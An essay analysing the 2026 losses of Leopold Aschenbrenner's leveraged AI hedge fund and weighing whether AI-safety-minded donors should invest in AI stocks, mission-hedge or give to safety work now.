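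He was also in a crowded trade, a position held by so many similar investors that they push the price down when they sell together. Investors had studied his 13F filings to buy what he bought, according to The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* (2026). Their buying probably helped him while prices were rising, but it meant many other people had reason to sell the same shares when he did.

The Wall Street Journal reported that rival traders worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and shorted it, expecting that he would have to sell. He blamed them for part of the loss. Traders can do this to any large investor whose holdings they can guess, but it is far more profitable when the investor has borrowed, because a moderate fall in prices can then force the sale they are betting on.

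His short positions increased his losses. He had shorted software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit because he expected AI to destroy their business. In late July, most of his AI stocks fell by more than 30% while the software stocks rose by a similar amount. An investor who owns $100 of AI stocks and is short $50 of software stocks loses $30 + $15 = $45 if the AI stocks fall 30% and the software stocks rise 30%. Without the shorts, the loss would be $30.

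Both positions were bets on the same forecast. If investors come to doubt that AI will transform the economy, the companies building data centres look worse and the software companies AI was supposed to replace look better. A short position in chip stocks would have offset some of the loss, as might the puts from the first quarter if he still had them. His own trades may have contributed to the rise in software stocks, since closing a short position means buying the shares back.

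### How big was the fund, and how much had it borrowed?

News reports give very different figures for the fund's size before the crash. NDTV reported that it fell from $45 billion at the start of July to about $10 billion. The Energy Mag put its size before the crash at $24 billion, and the Financial Times put it at more than $20 billion.

A fund left with $10 billion after a 67% loss would have started with about $30 billion, and none of these figures matches that. The same loss would have cut $45 billion to $15 billion, and $24 billion to $8 billion. Timing may explain part of the gap. If the $24 billion figure is from the end of May, June's gain would have raised it to $35 billion, and July's loss would have left about $12 billion. The $45 billion might include assets bought with borrowed money, although Roytburg calls it capital.

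The estimates of the loss in dollars also depend on the $45 billion figure, so neither is reliable if that figure is wrong. The New Yorker's estimate of $30 billion, which Lutz (2026) repeats in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, is 67% of $45 billion. The Free Press's estimate of $35 billion is $45 billion minus $10 billion.

Calcalist, citing Reuters, applied the 67% fall to the listed portfolio alone. That can't be right if the other figures are correct, because a 67% fall from $539 leaves $178, which matches Aschenbrenner's statement that the whole fund was still up around 80% for the year.

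Reports of the fund's leverage are confusing because "4x" has two meanings. It usually means that three of every four dollars invested are borrowed. Roytburg, citing the Journal, writes that Aschenbrenner was "leveraged three to four times" and explains this as three to four dollars borrowed for every dollar of capital. That is 4x to 5x by the usual definition, and a fall of 20% to 25% would wipe out the investor's capital.

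His stocks fell by more than that. At a constant 4x leverage, a 30% fall would cost 120% of the investors' money, before counting the losses on software. The fund lost 67%, so it can't have kept all its money in those stocks at 4x throughout the fall. Most likely the ratio applied only to the listed portfolio, and the private holdings limited the loss. He also sold stock as prices fell.

### Starting again

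A week after the sale to Citadel, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* that Aschenbrenner was buying again, with a new $400 million bet.

The fund's 13F positions were worth $1.58 billion on 30 September, according to 晓静 (2026) in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. That was about 92% less than three months earlier, mostly because the fund had sold shares to Citadel and used the cash to repay debt. The fund's loss for the quarter was smaller, at 65% after fees.

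More than $440 million of the new holdings was in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. Aschenbrenner also owned call options on the cloud company Nebius, SanDisk, Bloom Energy and a fund of memory stocks. Call options can magnify gains much as borrowing does, but without the risk of a margin call.

AI stocks fell in October. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that SharonAI lost 58% in the month, the crypto miner IREN 41% and Nebius 35%. If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them, or roughly 2.5% of its assets, but no lender could have forced it to sell. The filing shows only what the fund held on 30 September, so it may have sold before the fall.

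In his letter of 24 November, which was more than 160 pages long, Aschenbrenner predicted full superintelligence in 2028 and more AI progress in 2027 than in the previous three years combined. He also expected more than 400 S&P 500 companies to end up with limited value. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) described the letter as showing the gap between how Silicon Valley and Wall Street view AI.

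Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reported that the fund had stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. Aschenbrenner was hiring a chief risk officer and taking no new money for the time being. His new standard was "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

Five days earlier, however, the Financial Times had reported that Aschenbrenner was talking to banks and investors about a relaunch with borrowed money. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) adds that he had not finalised either the borrowing or a plan to raise more capital in 2027. This is compatible with his letter, which left open borrowing again at lower levels. His July promise to avoid leverage also applied only "while we draw the lessons from these developments", although some reports presented it as permanent.

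The fund is still concentrated, even without debt. Before Anthropic went public, the fund's stake in it was worth an estimated $5 billion, close to half of the fund's assets. Aschenbrenner has indicated that he may reduce this, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). If half the fund were in Anthropic and the shares halved, investors would lose 25%, which an unleveraged fund can survive.

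### Was only the leverage wrong?

The case for Aschenbrenner is that he was broadly right about AI but borrowed too much. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that the boom he predicted in chips, data centres and power is happening. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the 2024 essay and found substantial support for its forecasts about technology and infrastructure, but much less for its political ones. Economic growth has also not yet reached the more than 10% a year he has forecast. Lutz notes that the US was on track for about 3% in 2026.

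Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, replied to The Free Press with a joke, "You never go full Kelly." The Kelly rule already penalizes volatility, so The Free Press is not quite right to take "full Kelly" to mean chasing the highest return with no regard for risk. In the example with a 20% excess return, full Kelly is only 0.8x, and 4x is five times as much.

The critics have the stronger case. Aschenbrenner can't credit his forecasts with the whole 439% gain and blame leverage for the loss, because leverage magnified both. Someone who owned the same stocks without debt would have lost roughly 30% in late July and could have kept them for the rebound, but would also have made much less in the first half of the year.

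The fund's early backers may still be happy with the trade. The fund reported gains of more than 1,000% from late 2024 to mid-2026, so $100 from an original investor had grown to at least $1,100, and about $385 of that was left after the third quarter. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 left. Later investors count for more in the fund's overall result than these percentages suggest, because the fund was much larger by the time they joined.

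If Aschenbrenner borrows again, even 2x leverage would be hard to reconcile with his promise to survive being totally wrong. At that level, a 50% fall in the portfolio would wipe out the fund's capital, and SharonAI, the largest share stake reported from his September filing, fell by more than 50% in October alone.

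## Invest, or pay for AI safety work now?

Someone might want profits from AI stocks for personal gain, as insurance against losing their wages to AI, or to give away. The same profit can be worth a lot for one purpose and almost nothing for another.

People who invest for personal gain can get much of the benefit before transformative AI arrives. Dai's trading profits let his family move halfway across the US to a better house and school with almost no stress, a benefit he would have even if AI never transformed the economy.

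Investments held as insurance against losing a job to AI have to pay off after the job is gone. Participants in the 2023 dialogue pointed out that savings are useless if everyone dies, and may not matter if a government confiscates them or AI makes everything abundant. A saver can therefore ignore those futures and plan for ones in which people still own property and need it. Kreutter added that most readers' largest asset is their future earnings. He advised them to earn money soon rather than spend years in graduate school preparing for a career that AI might cut short.

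### Would savings keep their value?

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L argued that money will buy more once AI can do most human work. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has dominated it. Once AI can do the work, anyone with enough computing power can run as many copies of the best researcher as they like. People without capital would lose their bargaining power, because neither companies nor governments would need their labour. Governments might still pay everyone an income, but Rudolf expects whoever owns capital at that point to have a permanent advantage.

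Beren Millidge was less optimistic about owners in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which he reposted on LessWrong after Rudolf's essay started a debate. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics. They lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years because most of the new wealth came from factories and railways that other people built. Millidge doubts that an index fund would protect investors from a similar loss, since it holds today's established companies and much of the growth goes to new ones. Anthropic, for instance, was worth about $1.5 trillion before an index fund could buy its shares directly.

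Suppose today's owners hold all the capital in an economy that then grows tenfold, and they capture half of the new wealth. They end up with 5.5 times their original wealth, but their share of the total falls to 55%. Millidge expects something like this to happen repeatedly, with AI systems gaining the rest. People who invested well could become very rich while humanity's share of the economy shrank towards zero. That would be fine for a saver who wants a house and good medical care, but not for one who wants influence over the future.

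A reader of the LessWrong version objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Another reader replied that this average includes only the families who survived, and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty.

All of this assumes that property rights survive. The economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel argued in late 2025 that full automation would probably leave the descendants of today's most patient AI investors in control of almost everything. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz asked why humans would still own the capital at all in such a world.

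Savings are probably most useful during the transition, when AI has taken many jobs but governments can't yet support everyone cheaply. AI stocks are a reasonable hedge for that period if the companies that replace workers also make large profits. The hedge fails if competition makes AI so cheap that people lose their jobs while AI companies' shares collapse. Someone living off their savings can't wait for the shares to recover, so they also need money outside AI stocks.

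Another form of insurance is a call option on the whole market. A LessWrong user who did not want to fund AI companies looked at options that pay only if the S&P 500 is above 10,000 in December 2029. One costing $78 would pay $10,000 if the index reached 20,000, about 2.7 times its level in early December 2026. Another user warned that, according to evidence from 2013, such options lose money on average, perhaps because gamblers bid up their price.

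Rudolf did not want his essay to persuade people to spend these years getting rich. He wrote that he would be sad if it led a reader to take a job in quantitative finance, because this may be the best time to do something ambitious about AI.

### Mission hedging

A foundation that fights lung cancer might do more good by owning tobacco shares. The shares gain value if smoking rises, so the foundation has more to spend when there is more to do, and less when there is less to do. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2017) called this mission hedging, which means holding assets that pay most in the futures where a donor's cause most needs money.

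This works only if an extra dollar does more good when the problem is worse. An advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit meets the condition, because it helps more people when more people smoke. In Roth Tran's model, the gain from moving a dollar out of one asset and into another is:

gain = (average good per dollar × difference in average returns) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the new asset does better than the old one in the futures where a dollar does more good.

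On the EA Forum, Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to AI. A donor who fears that AI will advance too quickly could buy shares in the companies advancing it, and would have the most money if AI did advance too quickly.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI stocks return 3x in the fast world and 0.5x in the slow one, while an index fund returns 1.2x in both. A dollar given now does 1 unit of good. If a later dollar does 2 units in the fast world and 1 in the slow one, a dollar invested in AI stocks does this much good on average:

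½ × (3 × 2) + ½ × (0.5 × 1) = 3.25

The result is very different if the fast world leaves so little time for safety work that a later dollar does only 0.2 units of good there.

| Good done by a later dollar in the fast world | AI stocks | Index fund | Give now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 3.25 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.2 units | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1 |

With these returns, AI stocks beat giving now whenever a later dollar does more than 0.5 units in the fast world.

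The example favors AI stocks by assuming that they return 1.75x on average and the index fund only 1.2x. In the first row, that assumption accounts for 0.825 of AI stocks' 1.45-unit lead over the index fund, and the covariance accounts for the other 0.625. Most of the lead comes from assuming that AI stocks are a better investment, which is separate from the argument for mission hedging. If AI stocks instead returned either 1.9x or 0.5x, their average would match the index fund's and their lead would shrink to 0.35 units.

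Real AI stocks may also follow AI progress less closely than those in the example. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022), Michael Dickens compared an index of semiconductor shares with scores on AI benchmarks from 2008 to 2021. The correlation was 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For the S&P 500 it was 0.15, so an ordinary index fund was almost as good a hedge. Under most of the assumptions he tested, donors did better with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money.

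Dickens had at most 14 years of data, from a period when AI was a small part of the chip business. The correlation is probably higher now that AI accounts for so much of Nvidia's profit. But AI stocks also fell in October and November 2026 over debt and politics, which have little to do with how fast AI is improving.

### Would late money still help?

Dickens compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might be the one that makes AI safe. If transformative AI is decades away, someone else will probably draw that idea eventually. With less time, there are fewer draws left and each matters more. This supports the assumption that money does more good when transformative AI arrives soon.

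However, he also considers that faster progress might make researchers less likely to finish in time, so extra money could do less good. Hillebrandt raised a similar problem with climate change, where spending might become more valuable as the danger grew and then less valuable once it was too late. When Dickens modelled wealth that grows only until transformative AI arrives, he found no plausible numbers that favoured mission hedging.

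A charity that receives a large donation a year before transformative AI may not be able to use it in time, because it still has to find researchers, and they still have to do the research. Political work may be quicker to expand. Participants in the 2023 dialogue suggested supporting sympathetic politicians and hiring top AI researchers away from the companies building advanced AI. They also considered buying up scarce materials to slow the companies down, but that would raise prices and encourage suppliers to produce more.

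The value of money donated later also depends on how much other donors have. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Many employees have also become rich enough to make large donations.

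Only part of this money will go to AI safety. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes charities for wild animals and other neglected causes preparing for donations from AI company staff. Pollard quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on what the money could do about extreme poverty. But even 5% of the founders' pledge would be $5.6 billion.

These donors already hold the kind of investment that mission hedging calls for, so one more donor with AI stocks will add little in a boom. If Anthropic's shares collapse, money from other sources will matter more. *When to diversify*, an EA Forum post, uses the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to warn against concentrating so much of the movement's wealth in one risky company. A small donor who wants to protect AI safety funding against a similar loss would do better to hold assets other than AI stocks.

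The timing favours giving now. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence will arrive in 2028, charities would then have perhaps a year to turn those donations into useful work. Someone with cash today can pay for research before those donations arrive, or help a small organisation grow enough to use a much larger donation later. If transformative AI is further away, waiting does less harm, but the donor will also be competing with more donations from Anthropic employees.

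For an AI safety donor who has no unusual information about AI stocks, the case for giving at least part of the money now looks stronger than the case for mission hedging. The case for giving now would weaken if safety organisations already had more money than they could spend well, or if Anthropic's new donors mostly chose other causes.

### Does buying shares speed up dangerous AI?

Someone who buys an existing share pays its previous owner, and the company receives nothing. Roth Tran notes that people often miss this, but adds that demand for a company's shares can help it indirectly, by lowering its borrowing costs or making its executives' stock options more valuable. Habryka raised a related concern in the dialogue: technology companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares, so a higher share price makes hiring cheaper.

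Mowshowitz proposed not investing in companies whose AI work could be short of funds. He thought Microsoft and Google effectively had "infinite war chests", so an investor's decision would not change what they spent on AI, and that Nvidia's limit was how much it could produce. But an investor could affect how easily OpenAI and Anthropic raised money, so he preferred to avoid their private shares until he understood the consequences better.

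The test is harder to apply in 2026. The largest cloud companies are borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, so investors' enthusiasm may now affect how much they build. Anthropic has also moved to the stock market, where most buyers get their shares from other investors. Even so, a $10,000 purchase is about one 150-millionth of a company worth $1.5 trillion. If that buyer doesn't invest, someone else will almost certainly buy the shares at nearly the same price.

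New funding for a private company is more serious, because the company can spend it immediately and might not have found another backer. Buying newly issued shares in a listed company also gives the company money, though a large one usually has many other buyers.

By this standard, Aschenbrenner's fund is harder to defend than a private saver's stake in Google. SharonAI is a much smaller company than Google and more likely to depend on outside money, though the fund may have bought its shares from other investors. Aschenbrenner also has a conflict of interest, since he publishes forecasts about AI while his fund owns shares in companies that gain when people believe those forecasts.

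Owning shares can affect a small investor's judgement too, even if it has no effect on the company. Someone with 40% of their savings in AI stocks would lose 20% of their savings if a new safety law halved the stocks' value, and might find reasons to oppose the law. Habryka tried to persuade friends at AI companies to get rid of their shares for this reason. He also considered starting a fund to buy shares from safety researchers, so that they could blow the whistle or call for a halt without ruining themselves financially. Companies often forbid such arrangements.

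Anthropic seems to take the problem seriously. Fortune reported in August 2026, citing Axios, that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy.

### Why Wei Dai turned down Anthropic

Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic because of moral qualms. He is pessimistic about AI safety and wants governments to pause or stop AI development, so he did not want to profit by helping a company build AI. In February 2026, he estimated that the investment would have returned about 350x.

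A LessWrong reader suggested he could have done a lot of good with 350 times the money. The reader also asked whether any return would have been high enough to change his mind, assuming his investment did not cause the company's growth.

Dai replied that he had no regrets, partly because he struggles to find people he can fund without worrying that they will do more harm than good. He considers Anthropic an example of well-meaning people making things worse. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, was trying to build safe AI, he thought it should campaign for a pause instead. Now that it is campaigning for one, he worries that it is too confident about one danger, AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and neglects others. He has often regretted directing resources to other people.

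The reader's argument is strong for anyone who does trust a charity. After a 350x return, each dollar given later would need to do only about 0.3% as much good as a dollar given at the start to match it, before counting any harm from helping Anthropic. But nobody could have known the return in advance, and a larger return does more harm if the money funds harmful work. Dai's doubts about recipients are also a reason not to give now, since a donor who can't find a trustworthy organisation has the same problem whether the money comes from wages or from Anthropic shares.
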